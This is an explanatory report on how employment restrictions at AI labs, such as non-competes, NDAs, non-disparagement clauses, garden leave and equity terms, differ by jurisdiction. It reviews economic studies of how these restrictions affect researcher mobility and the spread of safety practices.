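# How employee mobility rules shape safety knowledge and dissent at AI labs

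## The contracts that bind AI lab staff and where they can be enforced

Employee mobility rules are the contract terms and laws that govern whether workers who leave an employer may join a competitor, reveal what they learned, criticise the firm or recruit former colleagues. AI labs, the companies that build advanced AI systems, use several such contract terms at once. How enforceable each term is depends heavily on where the worker lives and works.

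These rules can affect AI safety in three ways. Researchers who change jobs take with them the methods, tests, routines and rules their old lab used to find or reduce the dangers of its systems, so a rule that slows movement between labs may also slow the spread of these safety practices. People inside a lab often learn of a danger before anyone outside does, and a contract can deter them from warning about it. Differences in the rules from place to place may also concentrate skilled staff in some labs and regions.

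When a researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities in a lab's London office resigns to join a rival, her notice period starts that day, and the lab may tell her to spend it at home on full pay. After her employment ends, a non-compete may keep her out of rival labs for another six months, roughly the typical length in Great Britain. A ban on recruiting her old team may last a year, and her promise of confidentiality may have no end date. If she promised not to criticise the lab in return for severance pay, that promise may be permanent too. The lab may also still control when she can sell her shares. A colleague with the same job in San Francisco could resign on Friday and start at the rival on Monday, because California does not enforce non-competes, but he would still owe the lab confidentiality.

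### What each term stops

A non-compete bars a worker from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after leaving. Employers normally put it in the contract that a new hire signs. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) cites a survey in which 35% of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations had signed one by 2014. It also cites a 2019 survey in which 54.2% of firms in information industries used non-competes for at least some workers.

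A worker on garden leave remains employed and draws a salary, but may not work for the old employer or a rival until the period ends. The original contract usually includes garden leave as part of the notice terms, and the employer decides at resignation whether to invoke it, as Google DeepMind has done with some London researchers. UK employers do not have to pay workers during a non-compete, whereas employers in France, Germany and Italy do.

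A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal information that the employer treats as confidential. The worker remains free to change jobs. Trade secret law would protect some of this information anyway, because it is valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But NDAs often cover much more. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) quotes one from the Weinstein Company, the film producer, that covered non-public information about even the "personal, social, or business activities" of its executives. New hires commonly sign an NDA along with other compulsory forms. NDAs also appear in staff handbooks, severance deals and legal settlements, and many have no expiry date. The paper collects estimates that an NDA or something like it binds between 33% and 57% of US workers, and 73% of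 those in computer or mathematical jobs.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even when the criticism is true. Unlike an NDA, it also covers criticism based on public information. If a lab's own published reports show that it halved the time it spends on safety tests, a former employee who points this out on television doesn't breach her NDA, because she reveals nothing confidential, but she may well breach a non-disparagement clause. Arnow-Richman and colleagues give the example of TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, whose clause protected its officers, directors, employees, investors and agents as well as the company. Workers may sign such a clause when they are hired, but it matters most when they leave, because the employer can then offer something in exchange or, as with OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, take something away.

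One kind of non-solicitation clause bars a former employee from approaching old colleagues with a job offer, and another bars approaches to clients. A stricter version of the client ban, the non-dealing clause, forbids business with those clients even if the clients make contact first. Workers usually sign these clauses when they are hired, and a typical one lasts a few months to a year after the worker leaves. Most AI researchers have no clients, so client bans matter little to them. A ban on recruiting colleagues can matter a good deal, because much of a safety team's skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people pass on mainly by working together. A researcher who changes jobs but can't recruit the two people she built a test with brings only part of that knowledge.

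Equity terms restrain staff indirectly, through money. Labs pay a large part of compensation in shares or share-like units, which employees earn in instalments over several years. Employees who leave early lose the remaining instalments. Vested equity, the part already earned, would normally be safe, but a private company's shares have no open market, so staff can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. The plan documents may also let the company exclude someone from a sale, buy back their shares or cancel them under stated conditions. Employees accept these documents when they receive a grant, often without studying them, and feel their effect only when they leave. Depending on the condition, equity terms can discourage any of the four acts: moving, telling, criticising or recruiting.

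### California and the other US states

Enforceability is how readily a state's or country's courts will hold a worker to a restriction. Courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, are among the least willing to enforce non-competes. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872, voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow or reasonable restraints, and it struck down a ban on serving former clients along with the non-compete. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya* (2018), a state appeal court extended the reasoning to a ban on recruiting colleagues.

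Two statutes that took effect in January 2024 went further. One makes it unlawful to put a void non-compete in an employment contract, and required employers to tell current and recent staff in writing by mid-February 2024 that their old clauses had no force. The other makes a non-compete void in California regardless of where and when the worker signed it, forbids employers to try to enforce it, and lets workers sue for damages and legal fees.

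Courts in other states can still enforce a non-compete after an employee moves to California. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, had signed a one-year non-compete under Massachusetts law before he moved to California in 2024 to work for a competitor. A federal court in Massachusetts barred him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California, for the year, and an appeals court upheld the order that September. An AI researcher who leaves a Boston or New York office for San Francisco runs a similar risk.

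North Dakota and Oklahoma also have long-standing bans, and Minnesota banned new non-competes in 2023. Most other states apply some version of a reasonableness test, in which a judge considers the restriction's length, area and scope and what the employer is trying to protect. These states differ on who must prove what, and on whether a judge may narrow a clause that is too broad or must strike it entirely. Massachusetts has limited most non-competes to a year since 2018 and requires the employer to offer pay during the restriction or some other agreed compensation. Washington State, home of Microsoft and Amazon, used a pay threshold, which in 2025 barred non-competes for employees who earned less than $123,394.17 and so protected few AI researchers.

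As of December 2026, state non-compete laws have kept changing, and an AI researcher's freedom to change labs still depends on the state. New York's governor vetoed a broad ban on non-competes in December 2023. A 2025 Florida statute lets employers hold certain well-paid staff to non-competes of up to four years. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* describes a wave of new state laws since a federal ban failed, but those laws protect healthcare workers.

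States also differ in how they regulate NDAs. After the #MeToo movement, a minority of states, including California, Illinois, New Jersey, New York and Washington, limited some uses of them. California requires an NDA to include a notice that workers may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. Arnow-Richman and colleagues warn that a company with offices in several states can write the most lenient state's law into all its contracts. They add that some employers in states that ban non-competes have unlawfully used very broad NDAs in their place. In every state, whistleblower statutes protect certain reports to the authorities, whatever the worker signed.

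### The federal ban that never took effect

For a few months in 2024, a single national rule seemed likely to replace the patchwork of rules on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer law, published its Non-Compete Rule on May 7, 2024. From September 4, the rule would have treated any new non-compete with a worker as an unfair method of competition. Existing non-competes would also have become unenforceable, except those of senior executives. The FTC estimated that non-competes bound about 30 million people, or one in five American workers.

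Employers and trade groups sued immediately. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) describes how three federal district courts reached different results that summer. In July, a Pennsylvania judge declined to suspend the rule. In mid-August, a Florida judge suspended it only for the company that had sued, finding that the rule probably violated the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic importance. Later in August, a Texas court held in *Ryan v. FTC* that the FTC had exceeded its legal authority and that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious". The court set the rule aside nationwide, about two weeks before it was due to take effect.

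The FTC appealed, and then a new administration took over. On September 5, 2025, the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop the appeals in Texas and Florida. The appeals court dismissed the Texas appeal three days later, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that helped bring that case. The FTC removed the rule from the federal code on February 12, 2026.

In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the FTC chairman who abandoned the rule banning non-competes called the clauses potentially "pernicious". But he argued that Congress had never given the agency power to ban them wholesale, and that the rule had not protected a single worker. He promised to pursue individual employers instead. The FTC had just barred Gateway Pet Memorial Services, a pet cremation business, from using non-competes, with limited exceptions. It had also asked the public for evidence, and Ferguson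 said he would send warning letters to firms in industries that rely heavily on the clauses. Such enforcement helps the workers of one company at a time. Among AI staff, the loss of the ban mainly affected researchers in places such as Seattle, New York and Boston, since it would have changed little in California.

### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts apply a reasonableness test to non-competes. A non-compete is a restraint of trade and has no force unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), a recruitment firm's six-month clause barred a former manager from being "interested" in a competitor, which would have stopped her from owning even a few of its shares. The UK Supreme Court found that too wide, but it deleted the offending words and let the rest of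 the clause stand.

Few disputes get that far. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimated that around 5 million employees in Great Britain had a non-compete. Judges uphold non-competes longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances, yet some last 24 months. The loser in court generally pays the winner's costs, so a worker may obey a clause that a judge would probably reject. About half the people in a YouGov survey thought their employer would be likely to enforce their non-compete.

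The Department for Business and Trade asked for views on four options for non-compete clauses: a limit on their length, perhaps three months; an outright ban; a ban below a pay threshold; and a ban below a threshold combined with a limit on length above it. A ban below a threshold alone would free shop and office workers but leave well-paid AI researchers bound. If the threshold were £125,140, the Department's example and the point where the top rate of income tax begins, the ban would not cover much of a leading lab's research staff. The Department noted that the combined option would reach "tech and AI", since with a three-month limit a researcher above the threshold would wait at most three months before joining a competitor.

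The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, replied in February 2026. Its response, also titled *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, reported that 26% of UK workers believe they have a non-compete and another 23% are unsure. In information and communication technology, over 40% believe they have one. The CMA backed the combined option. It reasoned that better-paid staff can bargain over terms and afford a gap between jobs, and that non-competes are more likely to serve a useful purpose in senior roles, where employers share plans and secrets. However, the CMA's own evidence includes a 2022 survey in which 90% of employees who knew about the clause before they signed had not tried to negotiate it.

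Start-ups asked for more in a September 2026 open letter, published by Inherent Labs, an AI company whose founders came from Google DeepMind, and signed by 20 founders. It called for an end to long notice periods and garden leave as well as non-competes (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). On October 9 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. He said some companies had gone "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*), but gave no detail of what the law would contain (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). Within days, finance and consulting lobby groups were urging him to reform the clauses rather than abolish them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The Budget that followed clarified little, according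 to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. As of December 2026, the reasonableness test still governs London contracts.

Even a complete ban on non-competes might not let a London researcher start her new job any sooner. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicted that firms would make more use of garden leave. The Department for Business and Trade had also foreseen this, along with tighter confidentiality clauses and the loss of deferred pay for people who join a competitor. It counted garden leave as an improvement because the worker gets paid. That protects the researcher's income, but six months at home on full pay delays her arrival at the next lab, and any safety practices she would bring, as much as six months without pay. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government will also look at long notice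 periods, and for AI labs that may be the more important part of the reform.

### How researchers measure the effect of a change in the law

Most of the evidence on the effects of these rules comes from places that changed them. Difference-in-differences compares how outcomes changed in those places with how they changed in places where the law stayed the same. Comparing California with Massachusetts alone cannot isolate the effect of the law, because the two states also differ in their industries, universities and investors. Comparing one state before and after a reform has a similar problem, because a boom or a recession may have arrived in the same years.

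Suppose State A makes non-competes easier to enforce and State B does not change its law. The hypothetical figures below are the number of inventors per 1,000 who change employers in a year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (stricter law) | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| State B (same law) | 60 | 66 | +6 |

The estimate is −4 − (+6) = −10. Movement rose by 6 in State B, so without the new law State A would presumably have gone from 80 to 86. It ended at 76, which is 10 moves fewer, or about 12%. Looking only at State A would understate the effect, since moves there fell by only 4. Comparing the two states only after the reform would make it seem that people move more under strict enforcement, 76 against 66.

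The method assumes that the two states would have followed parallel paths if the law had not changed. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the states followed similar trends in the years before the change. The assumption is more plausible if the law changed for reasons unrelated to the local job market. Johnson and colleagues, who scored how strictly every state enforced non-competes in each year from 1991 to 2014, found that most changes came from court decisions that set a precedent. A judge deciding one employer's dispute is less likely than a legislature to be reacting to a slump in hiring or invention.

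Real reforms are harder to compare than those in the table because states change their laws in different years, by different amounts and in both directions. A state still adjusting to its own reform is also a poor comparison for one that reforms later. Johnson and colleagues therefore built a separate comparison around each state's first change and pooled the results. Spillovers are harder to handle. If inventors leave State A for State B because of the new law, State B's figures change too, and State B is no longer a guide to what would have happened in State A without the reform.

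The estimates measure the average effect of a change in non-compete law across a state's whole workforce. That workforce includes many people who never signed a non-compete and others who keep obeying clauses that no court would uphold. The effect of one AI lab's contract on one safety researcher could therefore be much larger or smaller.

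## What non-competes do to the movement of inventors and to invention

Lawyers and economists disagree about whether non-competes help or hinder invention. Both sides accept that the clauses keep some skilled people with their current employers. Critics think this deprives firms of ideas, while defenders think firms would spend less on research if their staff could take the results to a rival.

### Silicon Valley and the hold-up problem

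Ronald Gilson, an American law professor, argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. Both were leading centres of the electronics industry in the mid-1970s. Engineers who changed jobs in Silicon Valley brought unwritten know-how with them, such as which designs had already failed. A firm lost out when an engineer left, but it also gained from the knowledge of engineers it hired from rivals. Economists use the term "knowledge spillovers" for the benefits one firm gets from knowledge another firm paid to produce.

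Gilson doubted that firms would reach this arrangement on their own. Each company does best if it restricts its own staff while its rivals leave theirs free to move. Where courts enforce non-competes, every company therefore uses them, and all the companies lose the spillovers. California's statute removed that option for every company at once. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, note that Gilson traced the statute to a "historical accident" of hurried law-making in the state's early years. He also warned that his explanation might not hold outside Silicon Valley.

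The case for non-competes is that firms may not invest in new methods without them. Suppose a company can spend $10 million to develop a method that is worth $15 million if the company alone has it, but $8 million if a competitor has it too. Once the method works, the engineer who built it can threaten to take it to the competitor unless she gets a raise, and the company would pay her up to $7 million to stay. Whether she leaves or gets the full $7 million, the company is left with $8 million, which is less than it spent. If the company expects this, it won't start the project. This is called the hold-up problem, in which one side can demand a share of the proceeds because the other has already spent its money. An enforceable non-compete removes the engineer's threat, so the project goes ahead.

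The same reasoning applies to training. A firm that can't bind its staff may teach them only skills that are useless elsewhere, or divide a project so that nobody understands the whole. Both effects can occur at once, so the dispute is about which is larger.

Silicon Valley's history can't settle that question. Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman, law professors whose objections Johnson and colleagues later tried to answer, re-examined the story in 2020 and doubted most of it. California's ban had gaps in those years. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that employers there could enforce narrow restraints, and the state's Supreme Court did not reject that exception until *Edwards* in 2008. Companies could also keep people by deferring their pay, or deter them from leaving with lawsuits over trade secrets. Accounts of Route 128 in the 1970s and 1980s describe plenty of job-hopping and many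 new firms founded by ex-employees. Barnett and Sichelman gave more weight to technology. Route 128 specialised in minicomputers, mid-sized machines that the personal computer soon displaced, while Silicon Valley was strong in chips. The Boston area also recovered, especially in the life sciences, although Massachusetts still enforced non-competes.

Barnett and Sichelman also judged the early statistical studies too weak to support a ban. A 2006 study that Marx and colleagues discuss found that people in California's computer industry changed employers within their region more often than those in other states, but the researchers could not tell whether the law or the local culture was responsible. Barnett and Sichelman thought the evidence did not show whether non-competes help or harm invention, and preferred to let judges ask in each case whether a clause is reasonable.

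### Michigan's accidental repeal

A change of law in Michigan came closer to an experiment. A 1905 statute had made non-competes void there, much as California's does. In March 1985 the state passed a general antitrust reform that repealed the statute, which made non-competes enforceable. Non-competes do not appear among the reasons for the bill in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. A local employment lawyer told Marx and colleagues that the change came "out of the blue", and another recalled that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language". Apparently nobody had asked for the change, so it is unlikely to have been a response to hiring trends. Two years later the legislature added a reasonableness test and backdated it to 1985.

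Marx and colleagues tracked the patents, up to 2006, of 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a move when two successive patents by the same person belonged to different companies. In the 2008 draft of the paper, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to move, relative to inventors in the other states. The researchers treated car makers separately because that industry's layoffs and recoveries strongly affected the state's job market. Inventors at Michigan car firms became more mobile over the same period.

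The 19.8% fall is relative to other states. Movement in Michigan levelled off in the 1980s while it kept rising elsewhere, so the result depends on the assumption that Michigan would have followed the other states without the repeal. California is one of those states, and its technology boom may have increased job changes there for reasons unrelated to Michigan's law. The study also provides little evidence about invention. Michigan's patenting kept pace with a weighted mix of the comparison states for about ten years after the repeal, then fell behind in 1995, partly because of California's surge.

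Mobility fell most for specialists. Marx and colleagues contrast a C++ programmer, who can find work in dozens of industries that don't compete with her old employer, with a speech recognition scientist, whose potential employers are mostly her old employer's rivals. Inventors whose patents were concentrated in fewer technical fields saw a further 12.4% drop in mobility for each standard deviation of concentration. Those whose patents built mainly on their own employer's earlier patents saw a similar further drop of 11.0%. A researcher who tests frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities is much more like the speech scientist, because few organisations build such models and most of them compete.

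Some people in the study's interviews and press cuttings waited for their non-competes to expire. When Vic Gundotra left Microsoft for Google in 2006, he did not contest his non-compete and agreed to spend a year working for neither company. Marx and colleagues call this an "involuntary sabbatical" and point out that only people with substantial savings can afford one.

### Fewer patents despite more research spending

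Johnson and colleagues studied invention directly, using 73 changes in state non-compete law between 1991 and 2014. They scored each state from 0 to 1 by combining the answers to seven questions, such as how broadly its courts define the interests an employer may protect. In 2002, for instance, a judge in a Virginia case held that an employer who asks existing staff to sign a non-compete must give them something beyond the job they already have. Virginia's score on that question fell from 8 out of 10 to 3.

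Many patents turn out to be worthless, so the researchers weighted each one by how often other patents cited it in its first five years. An average change in the law moved the index by 0.080, and the estimated effect of the index on the logarithm of patenting was −2.56. A state that tightened its law by the average amount would therefore produce

e^(−2.56 × 0.080) ≈ 0.82

of the patents it would otherwise have produced in a given field of technology, a loss of about 18%. A comparison of whole states gave 16%. The loss built up over ten years. States that changed their law had followed similar trends to the others beforehand, which supports the comparison, and the estimate was negative in 10 of the 15 states that the researchers could examine one by one. They had set aside California, Washington and Vermont because no other state's patenting followed a comparable path. Putting them back made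 the loss, if anything, larger.

Patents could fall without a fall in invention if firms that are confident their staff can't leave keep ideas secret instead of patenting them. Johnson and colleagues looked at medicines and medical devices, where competitors can easily copy a product and firms patent nearly everything. Patents fell there too, although the estimate is less certain. They also found almost no change in the trade secrets that listed companies reported in their annual filings after non-compete rules tightened.

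The results on spending support the hold-up theory. After an average tightening, listed companies raised their research and development spending by 10.4%, while their spending on buildings and equipment stayed the same. But their citation-weighted patents fell by 31.8%.

One explanation, from Gilson's theory, is that the companies were learning less from each other. To test this, Johnson and colleagues compared patents that cited at least one other American company's patent with those that cited none. If non-competes slow the spread of knowledge, the first group should fall more. The estimates imply that an average tightening cut the first group by roughly 12% and the second by about 4%. However, over the full ten years the gap between the two could easily be chance (p = 0.29). In the first five years it was wider, but still only weakly significant (p = 0.07). In a separate comparison of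 technologies, patenting fell most in the fields where inventors' movement fell most. Johnson and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because some third factor could have reduced both.

### How far movement fell

Job changes are hard to count from patent records because a move appears only if the inventor patents both before and after it. When a stricter law reduces patenting, more of the moves that happen go unrecorded. To correct for this, Johnson and colleagues simulated job changes by giving every inventor an 8% chance of moving each year, whatever the law, and measured how far a stricter law seemed to reduce the simulated moves. Subtracting this false effect reduced the estimated fall in moves from about 11% to 3.5%.

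A 3.5% fall in moves seems too small to produce a loss of 16–18% in patents by itself. Either each lost move prevents many patents, or stricter law also harms invention in some other way. For example, inventors may put in less effort when they can't move to the employer that would pay them most.

Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, found a much larger effect on movement. They studied 26 changes in state law between 1991 and 2016, 17 of them tightenings, and compared each state with others that had not changed their law recently. One of the changes was a 2004 decision of the Ohio Supreme Court, which held, unlike the Virginia judge, that keeping your job was enough in return for signing a non-compete. Ohio employers could now bind existing staff to non-competes without offering them anything more. Ohio's patenting then dropped below that of a "synthetic Ohio",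 a weighted mix of states whose law had not changed. Because the decline might have reflected the state's troubled transport industry, Reinmuth and Rockall also looked at inventors of business software and found that their patenting fell too. Moves between employers inside Ohio dropped sharply below moves into and out of the state, as one would expect, since a non-compete usually covers only a limited area.

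Reinmuth and Rockall later reported that, across all states, patenting fell by about 14% within five years of a typical tightening of non-compete rules. The share of inventors who changed employers fell by 31%, and by 64% at firms that had received venture capital. Patenting fell by 32% in young technical fields, including many in software, compared with about 13% in older ones. Firms also cited their own patents more and other firms' patents less.

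The gap between 3.5% and 31% comes at least partly from how the studies defined a move. Johnson and colleagues counted any change of company. The 2024 draft by Reinmuth and Rockall counted only moves within the same state and industry, the kind a non-compete is designed to stop. Those moves are also rare, with a base rate of about 0.5%, so a small absolute change is a large percentage change. Some inventors who can't join a competitor go elsewhere. Mueller (2022) found that stricter enforcement made inventors more likely to switch industry, and that the economy lost some of the value of their skills when they did. Johnson and colleagues' measure would count an inventor who leaves a chip maker for a medical-device company as mobile, even though the chip industry loses her knowledge.

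### Where the recent studies disagree

The two teams reach different conclusions about new firms. Johnson and colleagues found that an average tightening reduced the number of new business establishments in innovative industries by 3.1% and the jobs they created by 7.0%. The effect on patents was about twice as large for start-ups as for other companies. Reinmuth and Rockall found no clear change in applications to start a business, and only a small fall in patents by new firms. Both findings may be right, because Reinmuth and Rockall counted applications from almost every part of the economy, including restaurants and shops that non-competes among engineers hardly affect. Their application data also begin only in 2004, too late for many of the legal changes.

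The two studies also differ on whether non-competes encourage established firms to innovate. Reinmuth and Rockall say the evidence contradicts this idea, because established firms patent less after a tightening, by about as much as firms in general. Johnson and colleagues found the same fall in patents, but they also measured research spending, which Reinmuth and Rockall did not, and found that it rose. Jeffers (2023), which Johnson and colleagues cite, found instead that tighter law raised investment in physical equipment and left research spending unchanged. *UNH Study Shows Non-Competes Can Stifle Innovation* (Sanborn, 2025) reports a finding by Zhaozhao He of the University of New Hampshire that stricter enforcement can lower the economic value of patents even when companies invest heavily in research.

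The hold-up theory also assumes that people who leave take valuable information with them. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr tested this in *Clause and Effect* with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The researchers randomly chose which offers contained a non-compete. Workers without the clause were 30–57% more likely to move between the competing firms, but there was no sign that information leaked. This is the cleanest evidence that a non-compete itself reduces movement, because random assignment avoids having to assume that two states would have followed parallel paths. It is much weaker evidence about secrets, because a freelance recruiter on a short contract probably learns little that is valuable to a rival, whereas an AI researcher may know how her lab trained its next model.

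Together, these studies answer much of Barnett and Sichelman's objection to the early evidence. The newer studies use dozens of legal changes, mostly from court rulings, and the two that cover all states find similar losses of patents with different methods. The explanation for the loss is less certain than the loss itself, because the direct test of knowledge diffusion gave a weak result and the estimates of lost movement differ so widely.

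### Google DeepMind's year of leave

The best-documented non-competes at an AI lab are in Google DeepMind's UK contracts. Former employees described them to Business Insider in April 2025. According to TechSpot's *Former DeepMind director slams noncompete clauses*, staff on prominent projects such as Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, often faced a six-month restriction, and senior researchers could face a year. HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025) adds that the lab typically kept paying their salaries. Press reports use "non-compete" and "garden leave" almost interchangeably for these terms, and a researcher waits just as long to start at a rival under either one.

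The complaints were mainly about lost time. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* repeats one former employee's question, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" The same person said a year was "forever in AI". A few weeks earlier, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, had written publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Google told Business Insider that its contracts were in line with the market, and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests because the work was sensitive.

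Google's defence is a version of the hold-up argument, and it is partly convincing. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, and a researcher who knows which experiments failed could save a competitor a lot of money. The argument applies better to someone who designs Gemini's training than to someone who tests the finished model for dangerous behaviour, because a rival that adopts the tester's methods becomes safer but not necessarily more competitive. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that DeepMind gives safety staff shorter restrictions for this reason.

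The clauses delay moves to rivals more than they prevent them. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026).

The value lost during a delay depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a researcher's knowledge loses half its value every six months. After *t* months of leave, the share remaining is (1/2)^(t/6), which is half after six months and a quarter after a year. The table repeats the calculation for knowledge that lasts longer, and for the three-month limit that the UK government has considered.

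| Time for the knowledge to lose half its value | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 years | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 5 years | 97% | 93% | 87% |

All three rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how fast an AI researcher's knowledge loses value. Six months might be right for knowledge of a particular model's weak points, which matters less once the model's successor appears. Some safety know-how may lose value much more slowly. Knowing how to run an incident review, or how to notice that a model is behaving differently because it is being tested, will probably still be useful years later.

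Delay can do harm even when knowledge decays slowly. A researcher whose knowledge halves in five years still has 87% of it after a year of leave, but her new lab has gone without it for that year. If the lab released two models in that time, it did so without the tests she would have brought. A three-month restriction might have let her arrive before either release.

### From patents to safety practices

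The evidence on movement applies best to AI labs. Non-competes reduced moves between competitors in Michigan, across the American states and in a randomised experiment, and they restricted specialists most. Safety researchers in London are specialists whose employer uses long non-competes and has the money to enforce them. The findings mostly don't apply to researchers who live and work in San Francisco, because they don't face this restriction. The size of the effect is harder to apply to labs, because the American estimates are for a modest shift in a whole state's law, which is a much smaller change than putting one person on leave for a year.

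The large losses in young fields and at venture-backed firms suggest that AI may be more sensitive to non-competes than the average industry. But patenting in those studies declined gradually over five to ten years, and every legal change they covered came before today's leading AI labs had products on the market. AI researchers also publish papers and share code, which may replace some of the knowledge that new hires would otherwise bring, depending on how much the labs still publish.

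Patents are a poor measure of safety. A patent rewards a new invention that someone might pay to use, but many safety practices are routines, such as asking outside testers to attack a model before release, or rules about who may approve a launch. Labs have little reason to patent these routines, and patent citations don't show when a rival adopts one. A 16–18% loss of patents therefore doesn't mean an equal loss of safety practices, and the two might not even rise and fall together. If free movement speeds up invention at AI labs, it also speeds up the development of more capable models, which could create new dangers faster than safety staff learn to handle them.

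The balance between spillovers and hold-up probably differs for safety work as well. A lab loses part of its lead when a rival learns a training secret, but it may lose nothing when a rival copies its test for dangerous capabilities, and may gain if the test helps the rival avoid an accident that would have brought tougher regulation on the whole industry. That weakens the argument that labs need non-competes to invest in safety. This reasoning applies less well to methods that make a model both safer and easier to sell, such as training it to follow instructions reliably, because a lab has commercial reasons to keep those to itself.

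Mueller's finding about inventors who switch industry may also apply less to safety researchers. A chip engineer who moves to medical devices can use little of her knowledge there. A safety researcher who can't join a competing lab might go to a university or a government testing institute, which a typical non-compete would not cover. Her skills could remain useful there, and a government tester may examine models from several labs. But she would not help a rival lab decide how to test its next model.

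## How safety practices travel when researchers change labs

Some researchers have followed individual inventors from firm to firm and measured how much each new employer used the inventor's earlier work. These studies help to estimate what an AI lab learns when it hires a safety researcher from a rival. Studies of whole states show how a change in the law affected job moves and patents, but they can't show what became of a particular idea when its inventor changed employers.

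### What a new hire brings

When a researcher who has spent three years testing whether a lab's models could help someone make a biological weapon joins a competitor, her new colleagues may already have read her papers. But people who want to apply an idea often also need knowledge that was never written down, and getting it often takes direct contact with the inventor, as Oettl and Agrawal (2008) point out. Here that knowledge might include how to word questions so that a model shows its full ability, and how to tell a truly dangerous answer from one that only sounds expert. She learned this by running tests alongside more experienced people, and her new colleagues will mostly learn it the same way from her.

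A researcher who changes labs also knows what failed at her old one. Reinmuth and Rockall count abandoned ideas and failed experiments among the tacit knowledge that inventors carry, and research papers seldom describe either. If her old team spent four months on an automatic grader that biologists then found unreliable, she can save the new lab those months by telling her colleagues about it. She might also discourage them from trying a method that would have worked on their models. Telling them could breach her NDA, but Marx and Fleming's *Non-compete Agreements* notes that employers find such breaches very hard to detect.

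A researcher who changes labs still knows which biologists are good at grading answers, and she still has friends at the old lab. An executive at the chip maker National Semiconductor once explained that engineers at rival firms in Silicon Valley all knew each other because "at one time or another everyone worked together". Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, quote the remark as evidence that engineers shared technical information with former colleagues even though their employers wanted secrecy.

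Routines are the hardest thing for one researcher to move. At her old lab, engineers may have handed over each model for testing six weeks before launch, and a manager could delay the launch if the tests went badly. She can describe this to her new employer, but she can't bring the engineers' habits or the manager's authority. A group that leaves together can bring more. Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite a study of Dutch accounting firms, which were less likely to survive after losing staff, particularly when they left in groups for a nearby firm. Some of that harm probably came from lost clients, which matter little in AI research, but the departing accountants also took their working relationships with each other.

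### How much the new colleagues learn

A firm may hire an inventor and still learn little from her. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) examined 3,976 US patents filed from 1981 to 1990, each by a single inventor who later moved to another firm. They paired each patent with one from the same technical class and year whose inventor stayed at the same firm, and counted how often the hiring firm's later patents cited each of the two.

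| Citations by the hiring firm, per patent per year | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit's patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |
| Gap | 0.0089 | 0.0335 |

The figures are tiny because each one counts citations by one firm to one patent. The gap grew by 0.0246. When Singh and Agrawal also allowed for lasting differences between individual patents, the increase was 0.0283, or 202% of the rate before the move, which means the hiring firm's use of the recruit's old ideas roughly tripled. The table also shows that firms cited their future recruits more than they cited other inventors even before the move, so comparing only the later years would have overstated the effect of hiring.

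Much of the increase came from the recruits themselves. In a smaller sample with closer matches, recruits citing their own earlier patents made up 46% of the additional citations. People who had already shared a patent with them made another 22%, and everyone else at the firm made the remaining 32%. Eight years after arriving, recruits still accounted for more than a third of their firms' citations to those earlier patents, although Singh and Agrawal had expected that share to shrink quickly as colleagues absorbed what the recruits knew.

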